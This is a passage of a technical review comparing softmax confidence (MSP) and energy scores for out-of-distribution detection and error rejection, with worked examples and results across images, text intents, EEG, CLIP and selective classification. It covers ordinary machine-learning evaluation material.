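Wei and colleagues report that LogitNorm improves the energy score too, but small logits limit how much the score can vary. If the two images with MSPs of 0.66 and 0.14 each have a mean logit of zero and nine equal logits below the largest, their energy scores are 2.99 and 2.31. Adding 0.7 to every logit of the second image would reverse the order of the energy scores without changing either MSP.

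### Training on outlier examples

Outlier exposure is extra training that teaches a network to spread its probabilities evenly when given unrelated images. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC to 98.57% for both MSP and energy, which removed the difference of about one point between them.

The likely reason is that training, if it succeeds, makes all the logits equal for an outlier. MSP is then 1/K, its lowest possible value, and the energy score is the mean logit plus log K, its lowest possible value for that mean. If the mean logit varies little, both scores rank the outlier below any input for which the classifier clearly prefers one class.

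The agreement is not complete, since MSP reached 96.29% and energy 93.12% when the unknown images came from held-out CIFAR-10 classes. Outlier exposure also needs suitable outliers. Wang and colleagues tried it with a ResNet-50 on four other datasets, including ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. With scene photographs as outliers, MaxLogit's AUROC for the easier new classes rose slightly on ImageNet, from 80.28% to 82.42%, but fell on the birds from 88.29% to 79.16%. With a large collection of web photographs as outliers, detection of new classes got worse on all four datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the success on CIFAR-10 largely to outliers that resembled the OOD test images, and such outliers are harder to find for large-scale datasets.

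### Does a large number of classes favour energy?

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2019 that MSP should work less well when a classifier has many similar classes. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise the argument, the classifier may be unsure of a familiar image's exact class and so divide the probability among several. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed replacing MSP with MaxLogit, which beat it by more than 10 AUROC points in some large-scale tests but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

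Suppose a network shown a photograph of a terrier assigns a logit of 12 to each of five terrier breeds, and all other logits are negligible. MSP is only 0.2 because the five breeds share the probability equally, even though the output clearly indicates a terrier. MaxLogit is 12, and the energy score is 12 + log 5, or 13.6. An unfamiliar object with a single high logit of 8 would have an MSP close to 1 but an energy score of only 8.

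This effect is real, but the number of classes does not predict which score is better. All six networks in Shijo and colleagues' study have 1,000 classes, and MSP had the higher AUROC on five of them. In OpenOOD's results, energy's lead on far-OOD images was largest with 1,000 classes but smaller with 200 than with 100. On near-OOD images, the difference between the two scores showed no trend with the number of classes.

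Wang and colleagues also found that energy was no better than MSP at detecting new classes with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. On the easier of two sets of new classes, the AUROC was 80.16% for MSP and 79.76% for energy, and on the harder set it was 75.01% and 74.96%. Energy did better than MSP, 87.04% to 80.53%, at flagging drawings and other artistic versions of known classes. A large label set may therefore help energy mainly when the unfamiliar images also look different from the training data.

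One reason may be that similar classes also affect OOD images. A model can split its probability for an unknown breed of dog among several known breeds, which raises the image's energy score just as it does for the familiar terrier.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared label sets of different sizes. On their convolutional network, energy and MaxLogit became less dominant as the number of classes and the inputs' distance from the training data grew, and scores based on the geometry of the features increasingly performed best.

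They link these results to neural collapse, a state that some networks approach late in training, in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their average and the class averages spread out at equal angles. Their convolutional network came close to this state on CIFAR-10, so the logit of the correct class was consistently far above the others, which suits energy and MaxLogit. Their transformer showed weaker collapse, and other kinds of score did better on it. However, they trained the convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned the transformer from a large pre-trained model, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and pre-training.

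### Predicting the better score without OOD data

Accuracy and calibration are easy to measure on ID data, but they predict detection performance poorly. Across all the models and detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the rank correlation with AUROC was 0.04 for accuracy and −0.17 for calibration error, and adversarially trained models accounted for most of the correlation with calibration error. These correlations measure how well detectors work in general, not whether MSP or energy works better.

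The logits of held-out ID images are more informative about that choice. If MSP is almost exactly 1 for most of these images, it has little range left for ranking inputs, so energy or MaxLogit is worth testing. If average confidence is far below accuracy, the logits are probably compressed, which suggests using MSP. If the mean logit varies widely between images, energy may be a poor choice. These signs follow from the formulas, and the mixup result on CIFAR-10 fits them, but ID data alone can't settle the choice because which score works better also depends on the logits of OOD inputs.

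An operator can imitate OOD inputs by altering training data, as Shijo and colleagues did to decide which logits their score should add and which it should subtract. They made half of their artificial inputs by blending two images from different classes in equal parts. For the other half, they fitted a single Gaussian to the training features and drew unlikely feature vectors from it. The score added the logit at a given rank if its average was higher for real training images than for the artificial inputs, and subtracted it otherwise.

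Choosing the signs this way worked better on all six networks than using the same sign throughout. It also needed little data, since reducing the training images from 100,000 to 1,000 raised the average FPR95 only from 47.78% to 48.09%.

However, the method was sensitive to the kind of artificial input. With the Gaussian samples alone, FPR95 on ResNet-50d was 95.44%, no better than chance, compared with 71.31% for the combined inputs. Even the combined inputs led to a poor choice of logits for MobileNetV3, giving an FPR95 of 65.40%, slightly worse than plain energy at 64.33%. A fixed choice of the 10th to 80th largest logits reached 60.84%.

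The same artificial inputs could be used to compare MSP and energy directly, by computing both scores and seeing which better separates the inputs from held-out ID images. Shijo and colleagues did not test this simpler use, so its reliability is unknown. Its reliability would be especially doubtful for a network trained with mixup. Such a network has learned to divide its probability between the two classes in a blended image, so MSP would flag the blends easily even if it could not detect a new kind of object.

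## Does the comparison come out the same for text, medical signals, pixels and image-text models?

Results outside ordinary image classification vary widely. In a 2022 test on written requests, energy detected far more unfamiliar inputs than softmax confidence did. On brain recordings and photographs of apple leaves, both scores were often close to chance. In image-text models used without further training, a softmax score works better than the raw outputs. In classifiers with a single yes/no output, a confident "no" gets an energy score that marks the input as unfamiliar.

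### Written requests

A dialogue system must identify what a user wants, such as checking a balance or booking a table, and detect requests that fit none of its known intents. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* compares MSP and energy on CLINC, a collection of short requests covering 150 intents. The classifier is a BiLSTM, a network that reads each sentence in both directions. The test set contains 4,500 familiar requests and 1,000 that match no intent.

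| Training set | Measure | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | OOD requests caught | 41.40% | 68.10% |
| Full | F1 for OOD requests | 44.86% | 69.64% |
| Full | Accuracy on ID requests | 87.16% | 88.71% |
| Half | OOD requests caught | 35.81% | 65.78% |
| Half | F1 for OOD requests | 36.60% | 66.52% |
| Half | Accuracy on ID requests | 85.02% | 86.42% |

F1 combines the share of OOD requests caught with precision, the share of flagged requests that are OOD. Unlike AUROC, these figures depend on the threshold, but a stricter threshold can't explain energy's better results here. With the full training set, the figures imply that MSP caught about 414 OOD requests and wrongly flagged about 430 familiar ones, while energy caught 681 and wrongly flagged about 275. A stricter threshold for MSP would have caught more OOD requests but wrongly flagged even more familiar ones.

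One possible reason is that the 150 intents come from only ten domains, so probability is split between similar intents, as it was between the terrier breeds in the earlier example. Energy also still outperformed MSP after extra training on 100 labelled OOD requests, with an F1 of 74.06% against 59.96%. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had made the two scores perform equally well. But the extra training for CLINC used a loss that directly separates the energies of ID and OOD requests, which should favour energy.

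Not all newer text detectors use energy. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) still apply a threshold to the largest softmax probability (MSP). They add a class for out-of-scope requests and train it on unrelated questions and on artificial outliers made by blending the features of two intents. They report F1 gains of 8–20% for out-of-scope requests over recent detectors, but these gains come from the whole system, including its two language encoders, so they provide little evidence about the choice of score. Energy can also fail on text. Li and colleagues found that both energy and MSP did no better than chance on pairs of sentences.

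### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained one convolutional network to tell normal from abnormal recordings and another to distinguish healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. To make OOD inputs, they altered the test recordings in ways that imitate equipment and processing errors. The AUROCs for the strongest version of each alteration, and for one of three changes of reference electrode, were:

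| Alteration | Normal/abnormal, MSP | Normal/abnormal, energy | Dementia, MSP | Dementia, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 38.3% | 45.1% | 47.0% | 53.1% |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 48.3% |
| Bipolar reference | 75.2% | 62.1% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz removed | 44.6% | 68.4% | 51.8% | 79.2% |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz removed | 51.1% | 53.6% | 55.7% | 56.4% |

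Averaged over all 15 versions, MSP had an AUROC of 52.3% on the first task and 46.3% on the second, and energy had 51.4% and 51.8%, which is too low for either score to be usable. The alterations were detectable, because a detector built on a separate generative model reached at least 87% on every row of the table. They also reduced accuracy on the first task, which fell from 80.5% on unaltered recordings to 67.5% on an equal mix of unaltered recordings and ones with a doubled sampling rate. That implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the altered recordings alone.

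All these alterations are covariate shifts, which most image benchmarks do not count as OOD, so the results are compatible with energy's advantage on far-OOD images. They also show that neither score is a reliable way to detect a misconfigured recording device.

Energy did clearly better than MSP only when a filter removed low frequencies. The first task has just two classes, which makes it possible to trace the difference. Write the two logits as m + a and m − a, where m is their mean. Then

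energy score = m + log(exp(a) + exp(−a)).

The second term and MSP both grow with the absolute value of a. If m were the same for every recording, the two scores would rank all recordings identically, so any difference in ranking must come from the mean logit.

Weight decay can make the mean logit nearly constant, as an earlier section explained, but it had little time to do so in this network. Bomatter and Gouk trained for at most 50,000 steps, with a step size of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01. With the AdamW optimiser, these settings shrink each weight by 0.0001% per step, or about 5% in total. The mean logit could still vary, and it probably fell when the filter removed low frequencies and rose when the channels were shuffled. This would explain why energy helped on the filtered signals and did worse than chance on the shuffled ones.

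### Diseased leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to sort 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The network classified the leaves well, with an average accuracy of 93.4% across the five classes, but detected unfamiliar images poorly:

| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
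| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

Switching from MSP to energy raised AUROC by 3.4 points on cars, hardly changed it on textures and lowered it by 1.1 points on flowers. These figures do not support Shah's description of the switch as a meaningful improvement. The directions of change match those on the image benchmarks, where energy helps with plainly different images but not with similar ones. However, both detectors accepted nearly every car as a leaf, so an operator would gain nothing from the switch.

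Shah reports two different AUROCs for MSP on flowers, 41.5% and, elsewhere in the paper, 58%. Reversing the ranking would turn 41.5% into about 58%, so one of the figures may come from a score with the wrong sign. Either way, MSP is close to chance. On the same network, the distance from an image's features to those of its five nearest training images reached 81%, so the features contained useful information that the final outputs had lost.

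### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, pavement or car, to each pixel. Each pixel has its own logits, so MSP and energy can each produce a map of unfamiliar regions. The two maps should differ most along the borders between objects, where the network often gives similar logits to two familiar classes. Suppose a pixel inside a road has the logits (8, 0, 0) and one on the edge of the pavement has (8, 8, 0). MSP is 0.999 for the first pixel and 0.500 for the second, so it may flag the border as unfamiliar. The energy scores are 8.00 and 8.69, and a higher score means more familiar, so energy does not flag the border.

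Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026) combine energy with a geometric score in *Energy-Aware NECO*. They find the main directions in which the features of familiar pixels vary. To compute a pixel's geometric score, they subtract the average feature vector from the pixel's feature vector, then divide the length of the result along those directions by its total length. An unfamiliar pixel can have a low geometric score because its features point in other directions, or a low energy score because its logits are small.

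The two scores have different scales, so the method converts each into standard deviations above or below its average on ID images. It then adds them, with a weight of 0.6 for the geometric score and 0.4 for energy. A pixel that is 1 standard deviation above average on the geometric score and 2 below on energy would get a combined score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2.

On a small set of driving scenes, the AUROC over pixels was 81.71% for energy, 82.80% for the geometric score and 85.39% for the combination. The predictive entropy of an ensemble of networks reached 81.24%, and its maps responded more strongly to object edges. The ensemble was still better at the strictest settings, where the detector must catch almost all OOD pixels. The results show that energy and geometry complement each other, but they don't establish whether energy beats softmax confidence on pixels, because Zhang, Huang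 and Cao did not include MSP among their baselines.

Some applications need one decision for the whole image. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) studies a network that outlines lung tumours in three-dimensional CT scans. Its MSP, MaxLogit and energy baselines average the tumour-class scores over all voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Averaging can hide a small unfamiliar region in a large scan.

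### Image-text models

CLIP is a widely used model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together. To use CLIP as a classifier, an operator writes a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. This requires no training on the operator's data.

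Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, add a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM). It applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest resulting probability, so it is MSP with similarities as logits, usually at a temperature of 1. They also trained an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With the thousand ImageNet classes as ID data, the averages over four OOD sets were:

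| Source of the logits | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to class sentences | Largest similarity | 69.08% | 83.59% |
| Similarity to class sentences | MCM | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| Trained linear layer | MSP | 59.89% | 82.04% |
| Trained linear layer | Energy | 35.92% | 92.26% |

Applying softmax greatly improved detection when the logits were similarities, but energy did much better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) when the logits came from the trained layer. All four cases used the same image network, so which score works better depends on how the logits are produced.

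Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. Cross-entropy pushes MSP towards 1, whereas CLIP's similarities remain close together, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. An unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to every class sentence, while a familiar one is clearly more similar to one of them. The largest similarity can be nearly the same for both.

An invented example with 100 classes shows the effect at a temperature of 1:

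| Image | Largest similarity | Other similarities | MCM | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.01104 | 4.766 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.01040 | 4.836 |

Only MCM ranks the familiar image higher. The similarities differ so little that a temperature of 1 is already high for them. At high temperatures, as shown earlier, MSP ranks inputs by how far the largest logit lies above the average of the others, and energy ranks them by the mean logit. Lowering the temperature to 0.01, CLIP's usual setting, changes the energy scores in this example to 26.0 and 28.0, which are still in the wrong order, and the softmax scores to 0.996 and 0.355.

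Cosine similarity, the measure CLIP uses, also ignores the length of the feature vectors, which helps energy in many ordinary networks.

Ming and colleagues prove that softmax cannot increase FPR95 if the similarities of unfamiliar images are even enough. In their estimates for 100 ImageNet classes and photographs of plants, the threshold on the largest similarity is about 0.26. An unfamiliar image's second-largest similarity is about 0.23, and at most 0.03 above the average of all but the largest. If the largest similarity is below 0.26, it can therefore exceed that average by at most 0.06. The MCM threshold of about 0.011 requires a difference of about 0.10, so MCM rejects every unfamiliar image that the largest similarity alone would reject. These estimates are rough, and the argument would fail with a threshold of 0.0105, which requires a difference of only 0.05. Softmax reduced the measured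 FPR95 on these images by 22.6 points, which is stronger evidence than the estimates.

The benefit of softmax is smaller on easy tasks. With pet breeds as the ID classes, the largest similarity did better than MCM, with an average FPR95 of 0.14% compared with 1.70%. Fine-tuning can also reduce the need for softmax. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) reports that the largest similarity detects unfamiliar images well after fine-tuning, especially when the ID classes are closely related. For medical image-text models, *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses MCM as the default score.

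Image-text models also let an operator give softmax a "none of these" option, which ordinary classifiers lack. The operator adds sentences such as "an unrelated object" to the softmax denominator, and if an image matches one of them, the probabilities of all known classes fall. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which adds neutral sentences like these, reports an average FPR95 of 32.79% with softmax and 63.75% without softmax.

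Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, compared this kind of detector with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Some of the averages they print do not match their results for the four OOD sets, so the averages below come from those individual results:

| Network | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 54.9% | 87.1% |
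| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 61.6% | 84.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Energy | 54.6% | 82.8% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | Softmax with extra sentences | 32.9% | 92.6% |

On the ordinary transformer, energy again had a better FPR95 but a worse AUROC than softmax. CLIP did best by a wide margin, but it also had far more varied training data and the extra sentences, so its result doesn't show that softmax is better than energy.

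Lee and colleagues found that detection still worked well when they added noise or blur to images but often got worse when they reworded the class sentences. When the known classes were breeds of pet, adding "a photo of a pet" to the OOD sentences made detection substantially worse, because every familiar image matches that sentence.

### Classifiers with one output

Many yes/no classifiers have a single logit f, and the probability of "yes" is exp(f)/(1 + exp(f)). This is the softmax formula for two classes with logits f and 0. The second logit is implicit, but it belongs in the energy score:

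energy score = log(exp(f) + exp(0)) = log(1 + exp(f)).

Take a classifier that looks for a disease in X-rays:

| Answer | f | Probability of "yes" | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident "yes" | 6 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 6.002 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Confident "no" | −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The energy score rises with f, so it ranks X-rays exactly as the probability of disease does. If the operator sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar X-rays, the 5% that the detector flags are the classifier's most confident "healthy" predictions. MSP avoids this problem because it gives equally confident "yes" and "no" predictions the same score.

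Rewriting the logits as f/2 and −f/2 leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes energy symmetrical as well. But energy then ranks inputs exactly as MSP does, because a single logit contains no separate information about familiarity. A network trained with two outputs also has a mean logit, which affects energy and can vary independently of the prediction. The EEG results show that this variation can hurt detection as well as help it.

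### Classifiers with several labels

A multi-label classifier answers a separate yes/no question for each label, because one photograph may show both a dog and a car. Softmax is unsuitable, since it would make the two correct labels compete. Haoran Wang, Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021). They compute the one-output energy score for each label and add up the results:

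joint energy score = log(1 + exp(f_1)) + … + log(1 + exp(f_K)).

A confident "no" adds almost nothing to this sum, and a confident "yes" adds about f. This property causes trouble with a single output, but it is useful here because an image that matches no label gets a score near zero. With labels for dog, car and tree, a photograph of a dog in a car might have logits of 5, 4 and −6 and a joint score of 9.03. An unfamiliar image with logits of −3, −4 and −5 would score 0.07.

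The sum also depends on how many known objects are present. A dog alone, with logits of 5, −6 and −6, scores 5.01. An unfamiliar image that weakly resembles all three labels, with logits of 2, 2 and 2, scores 6.38 and so looks more familiar. The one-output problem returns if a familiar image can correctly have no labels, as with a healthy chest X-ray in a classifier that lists only diseases. It can also be unclear whether an image should count as OOD, for example when a leaf has one known and one unknown disease. Shah excluded images with several labels partly for this reason.

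Separate yes/no outputs may help even when each image has only one label. Shah replaced the softmax layer of the leaf classifier with five such outputs and used their largest probability as the score. AUROC rose from 48.2% to 75.1% on cars, from 77.5% to 84.4% on textures and from 41.5% to 79.4% on flowers, without any OOD training data. Shah argues that this works because all five probabilities can be low at once, which softmax does not allow. The training loss also matters because it compares each logit with a fixed zero, which removes the arbitrary offset that ordinary cross-entropy allows. At the threshold that accepts 95% of leaves, the new detector still accepted 90.4% of the cars, 66% of the textures and 74.5% of the flowers.

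## Which score is better at catching the classifier's own mistakes?

Softmax confidence is clearly better than energy at catching familiar inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. An operator usually wants to reject these inputs too, because a wrong label can do harm whether or not the input was familiar. But OOD benchmarks count a detector as correct when it accepts a misclassified familiar image.

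Misclassification detection means telling a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on ID inputs. A system that declines to answer when its score is too low performs selective prediction, also called selective classification. Researchers in this area call MSP "softmax response", and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes it as the most popular technique of its kind.

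### A close call between two known classes

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses receives a clear photograph of a cat and a blurred one of an animal that could be a cat or a dog:

| Photograph | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (9, 3, 1) | 0.997 | 9.003 |
| Blurred | (9, 8.8, 1) | 0.550 | 9.598 |

If the probabilities are accurate, "cat" is the wrong answer for 45% of photographs like the blurred one and only 0.3% of those like the clear one. MSP therefore ranks the blurred photograph much lower. Energy ranks it higher, because the close second-place class increases the remainder R. This order is harmless in OOD detection, where both photographs count as familiar, but wrong for catching mistakes.

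Cross-entropy trains the softmax output to match the true probability of each label. If the match were exact, MSP would be the probability that the answer is right, and no other score could do better on ID inputs. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) therefore expected detectors that move away from the softmax output to be worse at catching errors.

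### Where energy's advantage comes from

One test used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants from iNaturalist as OOD inputs. Energy did better than MSP in the usual OOD test, but it was no better at separating correctly classified ID images from the OOD images. Its advantage came from giving misclassified ID images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones.

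Energy can lower FPR95 by ranking ambiguous ID images above more of the OOD ones. But here many of those ID images were among the 19% that the network misclassified, and an operator gains nothing from accepting them with wrong labels.

Xia and Bouganis (2024), in *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, extended the comparison to ten OOD sets. Here the threshold accepts 95% of the correctly classified ID images, and the table gives the shares of errors and OOD images that also pass:

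| Network | Errors accepted, MSP | Errors accepted, energy | OOD accepted, MSP | OOD accepted, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.13% | 69.79% | 41.30% | 32.64% |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.10% | 68.01% | 38.60% | 34.31% |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.83% | 66.57% | 38.79% | 36.74% |

MSP separated right answers from wrong ones better than energy on all three networks, with an AUROC of about 90% compared with about 82%. MSP still missed about half of the errors at this threshold.

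Over all ten sets, energy detected more OOD images than MSP, but its advantage came mainly from images that look very different from the training data. On the ResNet-50, energy accepted 15.8% of textures, satellite images, medical images and random noise on average, compared with 34.8% for MSP. On the four sets of photographs that most resemble the training data, it accepted slightly more than MSP (46.3% against 44.8%).

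### Misclassified images in the 56-model study

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well detectors separate correct from incorrect answers in their study of 56 ResNet-50 models. They report AUROCs for MSP and two detectors that use the network's features. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to those of training images, and GRAM uses statistics of the activations in several layers.

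| Detector | Correct against incorrect | Correct against OOD | Incorrect against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

MSP is the best of the three on both comparisons that matter to an operator who wants to reject both errors and OOD inputs, but it would rank last on a standard OOD benchmark. KNN's AUROC over all ID images is 87.93%, which implies that about 23% of them were misclassified. With the same proportion, MSP's overall AUROC would be about 85%, because it often fails to separate misclassified images from OOD ones.

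That confusion does matter if the two kinds of input need different treatment, for example if a person should relabel the errors while the OOD images are used to help define a new class. GRAM is much better at telling errors from OOD images, but its AUROC for catching errors is no better than chance.

Krumpl and colleagues plot the results for energy but don't give the averages. They report that detectors relying only on the classifier's outputs, including energy, lose the most accuracy on misclassified images. The exception is models trained with MixUp or CutMix, where every detector separated OOD images from misclassified images about as well as from correctly classified ones.

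### Treating every failure alike

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that if OOD detection is meant to catch the classifier's failures, it should be judged by whether it does. This also avoids some arguments about what counts as OOD. If a classifier trained to tell apes from bears receives a photograph of an ape species missing from its training data, people may disagree about whether the photograph is OOD, but the correct answer is still "ape".

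Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the error rate among accepted inputs averaged over all thresholds. If four answers, ranked from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates after each one are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. Moving the wrong answer to last place reduces the average to 6.3%. The AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the score, so a method cannot look better by making the classifier produce more errors that are easy to catch.

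Jaeger and colleagues found that MSP performed best overall when they compared methods from several fields on corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The data included tissue slides and wildlife camera photographs. Some of the methods averaged 50 randomised runs of the network, and others trained it to predict its own errors. The researchers excluded misclassified ID images from the new-class test, so it measured only how well a score separates correctly classified ID images from OOD inputs.

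Later work supports MSP, with reservations about how the classifier was trained. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes two networks that learn during training when to decline to answer: SelectiveNet, which learns to classify and reject at the same time, and Deep Gamblers, which adds an extra class for abstaining. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that MSP is a strong confidence score even on these networks when their own rejection mechanisms are switched off.

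However, *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2024) found that many ordinary classifiers have poor confidence scores even when they are accurate. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) identifies label smoothing as one cause. To fix the scores, Cattelan and Silva divide the logits by their p-norm, a measure of their overall size, and use the largest result as the score. With p = 2, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared logits, and the score is 0.943 for the clear photograph above and 0.713 for the blurred one. Like MSP, this score is lower when another class is a close competitor. Unlike energy, it does not depend on the overall size of the logits. After this correction, a classifier's performance at selective classification depended almost entirely on its accuracy, and this also held under distribution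 shift.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) identifies a related weakness of MSP. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can change how MSP ranks inputs, just as changing the temperature can, even though the predictions stay the same. The paper proposes scores based on margins between the raw logits and reports that they are more reliable for rejecting errors and OOD inputs together.

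### Counting the cost of both kinds of failure

Energy is better than MSP at rejecting OOD inputs but worse at rejecting errors, so an operator who wants to reject both has to make a tradeoff. Suppose the ResNet-50 from the table above receives 1,000 familiar inputs and misclassifies 190. With thresholds that accept 95% of correct answers, MSP accepts 99 of the errors and energy accepts 133. If 100 OOD inputs also arrive, MSP accepts 41 and energy 33.

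Suppose each accepted error costs $10. The total then depends on how many OOD inputs arrive and what each accepted one costs:

| OOD inputs | Cost of accepting one | Total cost, MSP | Total cost, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 | $1,400 | $1,660 |
| 100 | $100 | $5,090 | $4,630 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $5,120 | $4,590 |

Energy is the better choice when OOD inputs are much more harmful than errors or much more common. It does less total harm if the number of OOD inputs, multiplied by the harm of accepting one, is more than about twice the same product for errors. If accepting either does equal harm, this requires about 390 OOD inputs for every 1,000 familiar ones.

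A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, so it takes fewer OOD inputs for energy to be the better score. With 50 errors instead of 190 and the same acceptance rates, about 100 OOD inputs would be enough. But if all the OOD inputs resemble the training data as closely as the four sets of similar photographs do, energy accepts more OOD inputs and more errors than softmax confidence does, so it is worse for any mix of the two.

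Xia and Bouganis varied the penalty for each kind of failure and the share of OOD inputs, and found the same pattern. MSP was best when classification errors made up most of the total penalty. Energy did better than MSP on OOD images very different from the training data once OOD inputs were common enough, but it was always worse on OOD images similar to the training data. The researchers point out that an operator can decide how much each kind of failure matters but usually knows little about how many OOD inputs will arrive.

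### Combining softmax confidence with a feature score

To avoid this choice, Xia and Bouganis developed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It combines MSP with a score S computed from the network's features, which should be lower for OOD inputs but need not say anything about errors:

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × [1 + exp(−b × (S − a))].

The constants a and b come from ID data alone. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average of S, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average S, the bracket is 1 + exp(−3), or 1.05, so SIRC depends almost entirely on MSP. The bracket is 2 when S is three standard deviations below average and 8.4 when it is five below.

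An input with an MSP of 0.95 and an average S has a SIRC score of −0.05 × 1.05, or about −0.05. If its S were five standard deviations below average, its score would be −0.42, the same as for an input with an average S and an MSP of 0.60. The feature score can thus lower the ranking of a confident but strange input while hardly affecting the order of ordinary ones.

SIRC works less well when confidence is extreme. If MSP is 0.9999, S must be about ten standard deviations below average to lower the input's SIRC score to that of an ordinary input with an MSP of 0.9. If rounding makes MSP exactly 1, SIRC is 0, its highest possible value, whatever the features are.

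With the ResNet-50 and the same threshold as before, the results were:

| Score | Errors accepted | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.13% | 41.30% |
| Energy | 69.79% | 32.64% |
| SIRC, MSP with feature size | 52.70% | 38.36% |
| SIRC, MSP with KNN | 52.27% | 32.63% |
| SIRC, entropy with KNN | 54.21% | 28.30% |

Feature size is the sum of the features' absolute values. Combining MSP with KNN detected OOD images as well as energy did and caught the classifier's errors almost as well as MSP did. In the cost example, the combination would cost less than energy or MSP alone in all three cases, at $1,320, $4,290 and $4,250. It hardly helped with new classes similar to the known ones, where the share accepted fell only from 59.74% to 59.39%.

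A feature score may work on some OOD sets and fail on others, but SIRC limits how much a poor score hurts detection. One such score, Residual, measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, and it did worse than chance on iNaturalist. ViM, a detector that adds Residual to energy, accepted 56.97% of those images, compared with 31.70% for energy alone. Combining Residual with entropy in SIRC raised the share accepted only from 28.01% to 28.51%. An extended version, SIRC+, combines several feature scores to give more consistent results.

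The extra computation and memory depend on the feature score. Feature size requires only a sum over the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 has already computed, and the detector stores just the constants a and b. For KNN, Xia and Bouganis compared each input with 12,500 stored training images, which takes about 26 million multiplications per input and about 100 megabytes of memory at 32-bit precision.

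## What do the two scores cost per input in time and memory?

Softmax confidence and the energy score both add almost no time or memory to running an image classifier, and the difference between them is too small to justify choosing one over the other. Both use logits that the network already computes, and neither needs stored training data. But scoring every pixel of a large image can take hundreds of megabytes, and low-precision arithmetic can make either score inaccurate unless the software calculates it carefully.

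### Operations

A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes performs about four billion multiply-adds on one ordinary-sized image. A multiply-add, the basic step of a neural network, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The last layer accounts for only about two million of these steps, because it multiplies each of 2,048 features by one weight per class.

The scores start from the resulting 1,000 logits:

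| Step | MaxLogit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest logit | 999 comparisons | 999 comparisons | 999 comparisons |
| Subtract it from every logit | none | 1,000 subtractions | 1,000 subtractions |
| Exponentiate the differences | none | 1,000 exponentials | 1,000 exponentials |
| Add up the results | none | 999 additions | 999 additions |
| Finish | none | 1 division | 1 logarithm, 1 addition |

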